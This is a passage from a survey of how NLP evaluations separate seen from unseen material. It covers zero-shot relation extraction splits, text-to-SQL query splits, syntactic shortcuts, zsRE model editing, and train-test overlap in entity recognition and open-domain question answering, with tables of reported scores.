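CompGCN's scores dropped clearly only on the two leaky tasks, as we would expect if leakage had inflated them. R-GCN's scores did not follow this pattern at all. Scores also varied by up to 0.08 between runs, and the cleaned data include some new facts, so these results are weak evidence for or against inflation from leakage.

### Choosing among unseen relations: FewRel and Wiki-ZSL

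Much of the work since 2021 on unseen relations in text uses two datasets, FewRel and Wiki-ZSL. FewRel has 56,000 sentences that people labelled with 80 relations. Wiki-ZSL has 94,383 sentences labelled with 113 relations by distant supervision. Each sentence has two marked entities, and the system picks the relation between them from a list. In the 2017 task, the system was instead given the relation and had to find the second entity.

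Chia and colleagues follow the usual procedure:

1. Draw 5, 10 or 15 relations at random for the test.
2. Draw five others for development.
3. Train on the sentences for the remaining relations, which leaves 60 to 70 in FewRel.
4. In the test, offer only the unseen relations as candidates.
5. Repeat with five random draws and average the F1 scores.

Scores fall as the number of unseen relations rises, but much of the fall has nothing to do with novelty. A longer list simply offers more ways to be wrong. Suppose a system prefers the right relation to any given wrong one with probability q, independently for each wrong one. With m candidates it has to do so m − 1 times, so

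accuracy = q^(m − 1)

ZS-BERT scored 77.9 on FewRel with five candidates, which gives q ≈ 0.94 if we treat F1 as accuracy. The formula then predicts 57 with ten candidates and 42 with fifteen, and the measured scores were 57.3 and 36.8. The table shows the same calculation for three more systems, with predictions in brackets. Thomas, Corro and colleagues (2026) retrained two of them, RE-Matching and EMMA, in *A Study on Building Efficient Zero-Shot Relation Extraction Models*, and the table uses their scores.

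| System | 5 unseen relations | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZS-BERT | 77.9 | 57.3 (57) | 36.8 (42) |
| RelationPrompt | 89.3 | 80.0 (78) | 73.4 (67) |
| RE-Matching | 92.7 | 84.1 (84) | 75.0 (77) |
| EMMA | 98.4 | 84.5 (96) | 79.5 (95) |

For the first three systems, the number of candidate relations accounts for most of the fall in score. EMMA's score fell much further than predicted, perhaps because its five-relation tests happened to contain relations that are easy to tell apart. A score on these datasets means little without the number of candidates. With five candidates, all three of the later systems in the table score above 89, which leaves little room for improvement on that version of the test.

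Scores also depend on which relations are drawn as unseen. On Wiki-ZSL with ten unseen relations, Thomas and colleagues found that the original systems' scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 points over three runs with different random seeds. Najafi and Fyshe drew five new sets of 15 unseen relations and retrained the earlier systems. ZS-BERT's score rose from 36.8 to 40.5 on FewRel but fell from 34.3 to 27.4 on Wiki-ZSL. RelationPrompt's fell from 73.4 to 60.3 on FewRel. The new draws probably explain only part of these changes, because Najafi and Fyshe trained every system for one pass through the data, whereas Chia and colleagues had allowed up to five.

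Individual relations also differ a lot in difficulty. In a harder version of the task, where the system must also find the entities, Chia and colleagues' system did well on "drafted by" and "sports discipline competed in" but poorly on "official language" and "employer". They suggest that very specific relations are easier because they limit what the sentence can be about. The difficulty of a test with five relations could therefore depend on whether it includes one or two like "employer".

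Chia and colleagues also use "unseen" loosely in testing their system, RelationPrompt. The language model GPT-2 writes training sentences for each test relation from the label alone, such as "She is the wife of Lieutenant Colonel George Hocham" for "military rank". RelationPrompt then trains on 250 of these sentences per relation, which raised its F1 from 49.4 to 73.4 with 15 unseen relations on FewRel. No person labelled the sentences, but they are still examples of the test relations, and GPT-2 could write the one for "military rank" because its pretraining text mentions military ranks.

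### When none of the candidates is right

The usual test guarantees that one of the candidates is correct, but Thomas and colleagues point out that this rarely holds in practice. They imagine a journalist searching a news archive for people who illegally financed elections in some country. Nearly every sentence in the archive is irrelevant, so the system must mostly answer "none of these". The 2017 relation split did test this ability, since half of its questions had no answer.

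They tested it on FewRel and Wiki-ZSL without adding any sentences. They ran each test set twice, once with the full list of unseen relations and once with the correct relation removed from the list, so that the right response was to reject. They also gave three systems a way to reject, in three versions:

- **Threshold:** reject if no candidate scores above a learned value.
- **Description:** add "There is no relation between the two entities" to the list as another candidate.
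- **Prototypes:** add five learned vectors that stand for "none", and reject if one of them matches best.

The table shows some results for FewRel with 15 unseen relations. The last column gives the approximate F1 of the same systems without a reject option.

| System and method | Correct rejections | F1 with full list | F1 without reject option |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, threshold | 9.8% | 29.0 | 70 |
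| EMMA, prototypes | 100% | 0.0 | 70 |
| RE-Matching, prototypes | 81.5% | 39.5 | 75 |
| AlignRE, threshold | 100% | 0.0 | 73 |
| AlignRE, description | 27.5% | 55.9 | 73 |
| AlignRE, prototypes | 65.5% | 59.7 | 73 |

Several systems learned to reject everything, which gives perfect rejection but makes them useless. AlignRE with prototypes was the best compromise. Even so, if the journalist ran it on 10,000 pairs of names, of which 100 express one of the 15 relations, it would wrongly accept about 3,400 of the 9,900 irrelevant pairs. If it found 60 of the relevant ones, fewer than 2% of its results would be right. With five relations, where it correctly rejected 99.1% of irrelevant pairs and had an F1 of 70.0, a similar calculation gives about 44%. Real archives may be somewhat easier, because in this test even the irrelevant sentences express some relation between the two names.

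Najafi and Fyshe found that training on wrong relations also helps a model choose the right one. Their model turns each candidate relation into a question and picks the relation whose question the second entity best answers. For every training example, they added a copy with a wrong relation and "no answer" as the correct response. With 15 unseen relations, these copies raised F1 from 29.9 to 61.3 on FewRel and from 28.4 to 61.9 on Wiki-ZSL. Without them, the model had probably learned to find an answer to any question.

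Large language models can extract relations without training on the task, but they do not clearly outperform small models trained on it. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) compared two leading commercial models with small models on relation extraction from general text. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.66. A model with half a billion parameters reached 0.83 after training on examples of the same relations.

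The 14-point difference between GPT-5.4 and the small model compares two different models, so it does not measure a seen-unseen gap. GPT-5.4 probably understood relations such as place of birth, which its pretraining text must mention constantly. But each dataset has its own conventions about when a label applies, and a model without examples has to guess them. An older type of classifier trained on the same kind of data also beat both large models, which fits this explanation. An "unseen" relation on these tests may often be one that a large language model already knows, but whose labelling rules it has not seen.

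### New questions with old queries

Similarly, a held-out wording can express a problem the system has already seen in training. In text-to-SQL, a system turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Developers usually divided the pairs of questions and queries at random. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) call this a question split in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* and show that it puts the same queries in both the training and test sets.

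Their dataset of questions about university courses includes "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" Once the course names are replaced with slots, both questions map to the same query. The dataset has 4,570 questions but only 211 such query patterns, an average of about 22 questions per pattern. A random split will almost always put some of those 22 in the training set and some in the test set.

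To show how little the question split demands, they built a baseline that cannot write a new query:

1. It collects every query pattern in the training data.
2. For a new question, it picks one of these patterns.
3. It labels each word of the question as unused or as the filler for a particular slot, such as "MATH" for the department.
4. It puts the fillers into the pattern.

Under the question split, this baseline was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. To do well on that split, a system must recognise which known query answers a question, which is still hard, but it does not have to compose a new query.

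Finegan-Dollak and colleagues therefore proposed a query split. They replaced the names and numbers in each query with slots, grouped the questions whose queries were then identical, and kept each group in one part of the data. The baseline cannot get any question right on this split, and systems that had done very well on question splits performed poorly.

They had to clean the queries first, because SQL allows several ways to write the same query. In ATIS, a dataset of questions about flights, they found 141 groups of equivalent questions whose queries were written differently, 380 queries in all. Without this step, the split could have put two versions of one query on opposite sides, as FB15k did with facts.

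They still see a use for the question split, which tests whether a system copes with new phrasing. That is enough if the dataset covers everything users will ask. But users also combine familiar requests, for example by asking which of Professor Smith's courses meet on Fridays. A system trained on requests about teachers and requests about days, but never both together, should be able to answer this, and only the query split tests whether it can.

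Even a query split can leave training and test queries with a lot in common. WikiSQL has 77,840 different query patterns for its 80,654 questions, so holding out patterns changes almost nothing. When table and column names are also masked, only 488 structures remain, and one of them covers more than half of the data. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses this stricter masking to make a split whose two sides share no structures. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes another option, holding out whole databases.

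| Split | What stays on one side | What training and test can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Question | a question with its query | the query with other names in it |
| Query | a query with names and numbers masked | the structure with other tables and columns |
| Structure | a query with tables and columns masked too | parts of the structure, and the database |
| Database | a whole database | the structure |

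The 2017 template split sits near the top of this table, since the system only had to recognise a familiar request in new words.

### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

A wording can also be familiar but new for a particular subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models come to associate a subject area with a sentence structure, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In one of its examples, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

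They fine-tuned the language model OLMo 2 on 21,606 statements about places, people, organisations and creative works, and tied each subject area to its own structure. They then asked for the same facts in another area's structure. Both the facts and the structures were in the training data, so only the combination was new. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model they trained, which has 13 billion parameters.

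| Words used | Subject's own structure | Another subject's structure |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Free rewording | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The drop from 0.94 to 0.40 is far larger than the 3.5 points the 2017 system lost on new wordings. Antonyms also barely changed the model's answers, though they should have changed the statement's meaning. Random words usually did stop it from answering, so the Paris example is more extreme than the typical result.

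The design of this experiment makes a large drop likely. Shaib and colleagues used neutral phrases, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the words would not reveal whether the answer should be a country or a musical genre. The structure was the best clue available, much like the arbitrary relation codes of 2017, and the model learned to use it. This shows what a model can learn from perfectly regular data, but ordinary training data are less regular.

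Shaib and colleagues then tested models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions for training language models. They again replaced each task's structure with that of another task and used synonyms for the wording. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.85 to 0.48 at judging the sentiment of tweets, and from 0.61 to 0.46 at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, stayed at 0.33 on the tweets and fell only from 0.84 to 0.81 on the other task. So the effect can occur with ordinary data, but its size depends heavily on the model and the task.

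### Holding out combinations of facts and templates

If each fact appears in only one template during training, a model cannot learn which part of the sentence matters. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studied this with very small language models and artificial data. It used 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, and 10 templates, giving 1,000 combinations of a fact and a template. Each template sets the positions of the two fact symbols and a rule for generating the other symbols in the sequence.

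They varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training, from one to nine, and tested the models on the remaining combinations of facts and templates. Every fact and every template appeared in training about equally often in all versions, so again only the combination was new.

The models always learned the combinations in their training data perfectly. Whether they could recall a fact in a new template depended on what made the templates different:

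- When the templates put the facts in different positions, models trained with one or two templates per fact failed badly on new combinations, and longer training did not help.
- When the facts were always in the same positions and only the surrounding symbols differed, one template per fact was nearly enough. The models learned a little more slowly but got there.

Using many templates per fact also slowed learning. After about 3,000 training steps, models with an intermediate number did best, but those with the most templates had overtaken them by 16,000 steps. A developer who stops training early could therefore wrongly conclude that varied wording does harm.

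Small models can reach the general solution even when their training data has little variety, although ordinary training did not produce it. Behnia and colleagues took a model trained on nine templates per fact and copied the layer that produces its output symbols, along with either its input vectors or its attention patterns, into a new model. With these parts held fixed, the new model trained on only one template per fact but recalled facts in new templates much better than it did with ordinary training.

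These experiments help explain why the 2017 system did so much better with about ten templates per relation than with one. They also show that the number of templates is a poor measure of variety. Ten templates that all put the name in the same place might teach a model less than three that vary its position. However, the experiments used artificial symbols with no meaning. A pretrained model has already learned that "job" and "living" are related, so it may need less variety than these results suggest.

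### zsRE and the survival of an edited fact

In model editing, which reuses the 2017 questions under the name zsRE, "generalisation" has come to mean something narrower than it did in 2017. A typical test works as follows:

1. Choose a question, such as "What is Steve Jobs's job?", and a new answer, such as "architect".
2. Edit the model so that it gives the new answer.
3. Ask the question in another wording. The generalisation score is the share of reworded questions that get the new answer.
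4. Ask about other things and check that those answers have not changed.

Steps 1 and 3 use the same entity, relation and fact. Only the wording is new, and only relative to the edit, since it may have appeared many times in the pretraining data. A high score therefore shows that one changed fact carries over to a new wording, but not that the model can handle new relations, or that an editing method which is itself a trained network works on relations outside its training data.

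How much the score means depends on how different the rewording is. The table shows the share of distinct words that each of three questions has in common with the edited question, counting "Jobs's" and "Jobs" as the same word.

| Question | Words in common | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the job of Steve Jobs? | 5 of 7 (71%) | yes |
| What is Steve Jobs's religion? | 4 of 6 (67%) | no |
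| What did Steve Jobs do for a living? | 3 of 10 (30%) | yes |

An editing method that stored the edited question and returned "architect" for any question with at least 70% of the same words would pass on the first question and fail on the third. With a threshold of 30%, it would pass on the third but also give "architect" as Jobs's religion. A test with only light rewordings and unrelated control questions would miss both faults. Versions of zsRE with back-translated rewordings are probably more likely to miss them than versions with the crowd workers' own templates.

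### Measuring how far a held-out item is from training

For relations, the simplest measure is the share of entity pairs in common. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* defines two relations as duplicates if

pairs in common ÷ pairs of relation 1 > 0.8, and

pairs in common ÷ pairs of relation 2 > 0.8

The same rule identifies inverses once the entities in one of the relations are swapped. Suppose parent_of has 1,000 pairs, child_of has 900, and 850 match after swapping. The matches make up 85% of parent_of and 94% of child_of, so the two relations count as inverses.

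The rule requires both shares to be high, so it misses a relation that is a special case of a broader one. Every (city, country) pair for capital_of is also a pair for located_in, but few cities are capitals, so the second share is tiny. A developer who holds out capital_of should look at the first share alone, since it is the proportion of test facts that training already contains under another label.

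Shared pairs are only one kind of closeness, as these examples show:

| Held-out relation | Training relation | Pairs in common | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| child_of | parent_of | nearly all, swapped | same |
| capital_of | located_in | all of the held-out pairs | same |
| place_of_death | place_of_birth | some | same |
| occupation | place_of_birth | none | different |

In a reading task, place_of_birth probably helps a lot with place_of_death, because both questions can begin with "where" and call for a place. In link prediction it would help less. The measure also fails if two databases use different labels for the same relation but cover different entities, because the labels then share no entity pairs. Madeddu and colleagues mapped synonymous labels to standard terms, which identifies such cases.

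Some systems ignore the labels and meanings of relations. *HYPER* (Huang, Galkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a link-prediction model that represents each relation by how it shares entities with other relations. The model was tested on 16 new datasets with different proportions of test facts that use unseen relations, and its advantage over older models was greatest where that proportion was high. In such a model, "sells" in a set of facts about companies can have much the same representation as "teaches" in a set of facts about universities, because both occupy the same place in the network. "Sells" is then a new relation to anyone reading the labels, but may be close to one the model was trained on. A measure of the distance between training and test relations therefore has to use the same information as the system.

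For templates, a developer can mask more and more of the wording, as in the SQL splits, and report how many test items match a training item at each stage. For English questions, the stages could be the exact words, the words with names removed, and the parts of speech. This is harder for a pretrained model, because nobody knows exactly which wordings were in its training data. A developer can instead ask for each fact in several ways and measure how often the answers agree. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) did this with five wordings for each of 60 relations, comparing a model's confidence under one wording with an average over all five that counted any disagreeing answer as zero. With the average, the typical difference between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.086 to 0.048 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.193 to 0.053 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma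 3. Disagreement between wordings is therefore a useful sign that a model has not reliably learned a fact, though it does not show which wording was unfamiliar.

Once the developer has measured how far each held-out relation is from the training data, they can check whether closer relations score higher. This check needs many relations. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.40 with the 24 test relations of one 2017 fold, but only about 0.18 with 120 relations.

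A correlation could still arise because common, easy relations also tend to have close relatives. To rule this out, the developer can train one system with parent_of and another with an unrelated relation of the same size in its place, then test both on child_of. The difference between their scores shows how much training on the inverse helps.

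## 2017 to 2022: Sorting existing test sets by what training contained

The splits described so far require new training and test sets and newly trained systems. Researchers can instead keep an existing test set, label each item as seen or unseen by looking it up in the training data, and score the two groups separately. Of the four questions about Turing and Jobs in the random split's test set, the two about occupations would count as seen and the two about where Jobs studied would count as unseen.

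Sorting takes little work because it needs only a system's answers, which researchers can often get from its developers. But the split between seen and unseen items isn't random. Common names and facts appear in training more often than rare ones, so the seen and unseen groups can differ in difficulty even for a system that never used the training data.

### Names that appeared in training

In named-entity recognition, a system marks the names in a text and labels each one as a person, place or organisation. In *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017), Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva sorted the names in 19 test sets by whether the same name occurred in the training data. The table shows some results for Stanford NER, a widely used system that relies on clues such as neighbouring words and capital letters.

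| Test set | Names in training | Share of test names unseen | F1, seen | F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC 7 (news) | 552 | 72% | 95.1 | 46.5 |
| CoNLL 2003 (news) | 20,061 | 50% | 95.1 | 82.7 |
| OntoNotes (news) | 33,676 | 45% | 95.4 | 70.6 |

The system did equally well on seen names in MUC 7, CoNLL and OntoNotes, but its scores on unseen names differed by up to 36 points. On MUC 7, it found 93% of the seen names and only 37% of the unseen ones. MUC 7's small training set probably explains much of this, though OntoNotes has the most training names and the system still scored lower on it than on CoNLL. Augenstein and colleagues note that CoNLL contains many cricket reports, where players' names appear in similar contexts, so the surrounding words may help the system recognise a new name.

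They also built a baseline that labels only strings of words seen in training, giving each its most frequent label there. It prefers the longest match, so it labels "New York City" rather than "New York". They concluded that the baseline's score consistently predicts how well trained systems will do on a test set. However, the correlation between its F1 and Stanford NER's across the 19 test sets is about 0.58, so it is only a rough guide.

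Pretraining later helped with unseen names, though not equally on every dataset. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, compared GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, with BERT, whose vectors depend on the sentence. On OntoNotes, F1 fell from 96.2 on names repeated exactly from training to 63.8 on completely new names with GloVe, but only from 96.9 to 81.1 with BERT. On CoNLL 2003, it fell about 14 points with both models.

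These drops also reflect the kinds of names in each group. In the CoNLL test set, 82% of place names were exact repeats from training, compared with 14% of people's names. Combining these shares with the number of names of each type, and leaving out the miscellaneous ones, gives the following mix:

| Group | Places | Organisations | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Completely new names | 17% | 34% | 49% |

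The score for new names is therefore largely a score for people, while the score for repeats is largely a score for places.

### Repeating the training label

Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*, applied the same idea to systems that find both the entities in a sentence and the relation between them. They sorted the test facts into three groups:

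- **Exact:** the whole fact triple appears in training.
- **Partial:** one of its entities appears in training in the same position of the same relation.
- **New:** everything else.

The baseline returns a fact only if it appeared in the training data. The table gives F1 on two datasets for the baseline and two versions of SpERT, a system built on BERT. The second version receives the two entities but no separate summary of the words between them.

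| Dataset and system | Exact | Partial | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04, share of facts | 23% | 34% | 43% | |
| Repeat-the-label baseline | 90.9 | – | – | 35.5 |
| SpERT | 91.4 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 69.3 |
| SpERT, entities only | 92.3 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 64.8 |
| ACE05, share of facts | 23% | 63% | 14% | |
| Repeat-the-label baseline | 37.9 | – | – | 23.0 |
| SpERT | 84.8 | 59.6 | 42.3 | 64.0 |
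| SpERT, entities only | 77.0 | 52.2 | 38.9 | 57.0 |

On exact repeats in CoNLL04, SpERT did no better than a baseline that only repeats the training label, so its score of 91.4 there is not evidence that it used the sentence. Removing the summary of the words between the entities did not lower its score on those facts, but lowered it by 4 to 6 points on the others. In ACE05, the entities are often pronouns such as "it", which can refer to anything. Repeating the training label works badly there, so SpERT must have used the sentence to reach 84.8. Labelling a fact as seen therefore does not show how much memory could help, whereas the baseline measures this directly.

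Taillé and colleagues also tested whether models repeat memorised facts by swapping the two entities in a sentence. Training contained the fact that John Wilkes Booth killed President Lincoln, and the altered test sentence has Lincoln assassinating Booth. On sentences about killing, SpERT's F1 fell from 86.2 to 35.0 after the swap, and its F1 for the original fact, which the sentence no longer stated, was 57.8. PURE, a system that finds entities first and then passes their types to a separate relation classifier, scored 52.3 on the swapped fact and 14.3 on the original one. The researchers acknowledge that SpERT may have learned about Lincoln from BERT's pretraining rather than from CoNLL04, but in either case it often predicted the original fact instead of the one in the sentence.

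### Hiding the names

If systems memorise names, a developer might replace the names with entity types in training, as in "PERSON attended ORGANISATION". Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, tested whether this helps with unseen entities. They took TACRED, a dataset for choosing the relation between two marked entities, and removed every test sentence containing an entity that also appears in the training data, which left 4,599 of 15,509 test sentences.

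Models that received both the names and their types scored higher than models that received only the types. The large version of BERT scored 77.0 with names and 75.8 without. On a relabelled version of the data, it scored 89.8 with names and 85.6 without. The gap was larger for RoBERTa, at 78.7 against 69.4, but some of it may come from the new symbols added to the text to hide the names, because RoBERTa also did worse with new symbols when the names stayed visible.

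An unseen name can help because the name itself has meaning. A reader who has never heard of "Reed College" can still tell that it is a school, whereas "ORGANISATION" could be an employer. Many of the names may also have appeared in the pretraining data of BERT and RoBERTa.

Models can use names sensibly and still rely on them too much. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) replaced names in TACRED with random names of the same type from Wikipedia. It found that strong models, including Zhou and Chen's, tended to infer the relation from memorised patterns of names rather than from the text. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (2024) reported an F1 drop of 48.5% under such replacements, one of which made Barack Obama the painter of the Mona Lisa.

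### Repeated questions and answers

The best-known study of this kind is *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020). It examined three popular datasets for open-domain question answering, where the system receives a question but no sentence containing the answer. Natural Questions consists of search engine queries, TriviaQA comes from quiz websites, and WebQuestions is a smaller set of search queries. All three had random splits, and no question appeared word for word in both training and test.

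They found repeated answers automatically, after removing differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. To find repeated questions, they sampled 1,000 test questions per dataset. Three annotators compared each with up to 50 training questions that had a similar answer, and marked any with the same meaning.

| Dataset | Question also in training, reworded | Answer also in training |
|---|---|---|
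| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

Most of the repeats were obvious. Of 100 pairs the researchers checked, 81 differed by only one or two words. For example, two questions asked who played Pink, one in "pink floyd the wall" and the other in "the movie the wall". Matching another 14 took some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and only five required more than that.

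Lewis and colleagues then scored existing systems on three groups of questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. FiD, RAG and DPR search Wikipedia before answering, while T5 and BART are language models that answer without searching. The last system finds the most similar training question and returns that question's answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, seen answer | New answer |
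|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART scored slightly lower overall than the program that copies answers from training. Weighting each group by its share of the test set suggests that about 86% of BART's correct answers were to repeated questions, compared with about 46% of FiD's. The overall scores alone could not show that BART had learned almost nothing it could apply to new answers.

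Repeated questions also hide differences between systems. FiD beat BART by less than 4 points on repeated questions but by almost 34 on questions with new answers. T5 did better than FiD on repeated questions and far worse on everything else, so T5 would rank first on a test set with enough repeats.

It is harder to say how much of FiD's drop from 71.3 to 34.5 is due to novelty. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries, whole numbers and famous people, are rarer in the new-answer group because they usually appear in the 79,168 training questions. Rare answers may be harder to find in Wikipedia regardless of the training data.

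### New combinations and new entities

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, looked at what makes the new questions hard. They used software to break each question into its question word, verb, entities and remaining phrases. They then compared these parts with the training questions, and four annotators checked the results. Suppose training contains only "Where did Steve Jobs study?" and "When was Alan Turing born?" The three groups would then include:

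- **Overlap:** "Where did Steve Jobs go to college?", a rewording of a training question.
- **New combination:** "When was Steve Jobs born?", whose parts all appear in training but never together.
- **New entity:** "Where did Grace Hopper study?", which names someone absent from training.

About 70% of the Natural Questions test set fell clearly into one of these groups, giving 837, 1,105 and 597 questions respectively.

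| System | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RAG | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

T5 and BART did worst on new entities, as expected, since they cannot look anything up. The three systems that search did worse on new combinations than on new entities, although every entity in those combinations had appeared in training.

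Scores also depend on how a study defines overlap. BART scored 67.6 on repeated questions in the first study and 76.3 in the second, though its overall score was the same. Liu and colleagues counted only close rewordings as overlap, which probably made their repeated questions easier. The size of the training set also affects which entities count as new. WebQuestions has only 3,778 training questions, so many of its "new" entities are well known and would have appeared in a larger training set.

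### Does a new name cause the lower score?

FiD scored 31 points lower on new entities than on overlapping questions. To test whether the unfamiliar names caused this gap, Liu and colleagues took 100 questions with one new entity each and replaced that entity with one from training, in the question and in the Wikipedia passages FiD had retrieved. This is close to a paired comparison, since the rest of the text stays the same.

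FiD gave the same answer to 73 of the 100 questions. Some of the 27 changes came from faults in the swap, such as the software taking too many words as the name of a song. Only three answers went from wrong to right, so familiar names raised the score by at most 3 points in this sample, and by less if any right answers became wrong. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 1 to 8 points, well below 31.

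The swap tests only how FiD reads passages, because they had already been retrieved using the original name. New names could still make retrieval worse, and retrieval was worse for both novel groups. The correct answer appeared in the top 20 passages for 89.5% of overlapping questions, 74.7% of questions with new combinations and 75.4% of those with new entities.

To separate the effects of search and reading, Liu and colleagues gave FiD one passage that contained the answer, mixed with random ones. In another test, they gave it only random passages.

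| Passages given to FiD | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| One with the answer, the rest random | 74.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| All random | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

With the answer supplied, the gap between overlap and new entities shrank from 31 points to 20, and the gap between overlap and new combinations shrank from 39 to 28. Search therefore seems to account for about a third of each gap. FiD could answer hardly any of the repeated questions without a useful passage (last row), which suggests that it was not simply reciting answers to them. It may still have used memory to choose between candidates in a passage.

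Part of the remaining difficulty comes from the questions. Among new combinations, FiD did worse when the entity was more common in training. Liu and colleagues found that the most common entities were often countries, which have vague questions asked and many similar facts written about them. For example, FiD gave the number of farms in the USA when asked for the number of farmers, and the average salary of a US congressman for 2008 when the expected answer was for 2012. New combinations contain only familiar entities by definition, so they are likely to include more such questions than the new-entity group, which may be why scores on them were lower.

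FiD answered questions with common wordings, such as "who plays x in y", better than questions with rare ones. Liu and colleagues also checked whether overlapping questions had more common wordings. The mix was similar in all three groups, so it does not explain the gap.

### Why these gaps are correlations

Models can even score higher on the unseen group, but neither of the following results shows that unfamiliar names help. Augenstein and colleagues trained Stanford NER on OntoNotes news and tested it on one of the CoNLL test sets, where it scored 55.3 on names seen in training and 70.1 on unseen ones. They suspect that repetitive cricket reports caused this, and the two datasets also follow different labelling rules. In Zhou and Chen's study, RoBERTa scored 78.7 on unseen entities and 74.6 on the full test set. They warn against comparing the two figures because the sets contain different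 mixes of relations.

A second system that never trained on the dataset can help check whether the unseen group is harder. Suppose it scores 60 on the seen group and 40 on the unseen group, while the trained system scores 80 and 45. The second system's gap is 20 points and the trained system's is 35, so training on the seen items might explain about 15 points of the trained system's gap. This assumes that the same questions are hard for both systems, which may not be true.

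*Complex Reading Comprehension Through Question Decomposition* (2022) reports that BART's scores rose with the share of a test question's words and phrases that appeared in the training questions. GPT-3, which received only a few examples in its prompt, showed the opposite trend. High-overlap questions were evidently not easier for every model, so BART probably benefited from the overlap.

The most direct test would be to delete the training versions of a random selection of the repeated questions, retrain the system, and compare its scores on those questions with its scores on the other repeated questions. Random selection would make the two groups equally difficult on average, but the test would require retraining, which sorting was meant to avoid.

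### Later models

The scores from 2020 and 2021 describe systems that are now far out of date, but the problem persisted in some later ones. *DisentQA* (2022) applied the answer groups of Lewis and colleagues to newer models and found that, given a relevant passage, the models did only slightly worse on answers absent from training. When the passage was empty or random, many of their correct answers had also appeared in training.

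Results for large language models are mixed. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) sorted medical questions by how many linked facts they shared with a training question. Accuracy was 82.0% with no shared facts and 78.4% with three, and showed no clear trend in between, but only 1% of the questions shared three. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) concludes that large language models do not rely on memorised labels to recognise names. Part of its evidence is that the models do much worse without training on the task, but this is not decisive, since a model without that training may have learned the names but not the labelling rules.

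In *Padārtha* (2026), a test of name recognition in classical Sanskrit, every model found seen names far more often than unseen ones. The gap was largest for an older statistical model and for language models fine-tuned on the data. Google's Gemini found 55.6% to 67.2% of the unseen names. The paper does not list Gemini as fine-tuned, so Gemini's gap may mostly reflect seen names being more common and easier.

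Researchers still use Natural Questions and TriviaQA, usually with a simpler check for repeats. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) removed 14 test questions that matched a training question after standardising capitals, punctuation and spacing, and notes that this does not detect paraphrases or overlap with pretraining. *Dr. Free* (2026) looked for training questions that shared an answer and at least 60% of their words with a test question. It compared 51,713 test questions from seven benchmarks with the training data of an earlier system, Search-R1, and found 1,108 such pairs but only 14 exact matches. This looser rule would still miss a pair that Lewis and colleagues found, "who has scored more goals in the premier league" and "most goals scored by a premier league player", because the two questions share only four of their 13 distinct words.

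Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for reworded duplicates of benchmark problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

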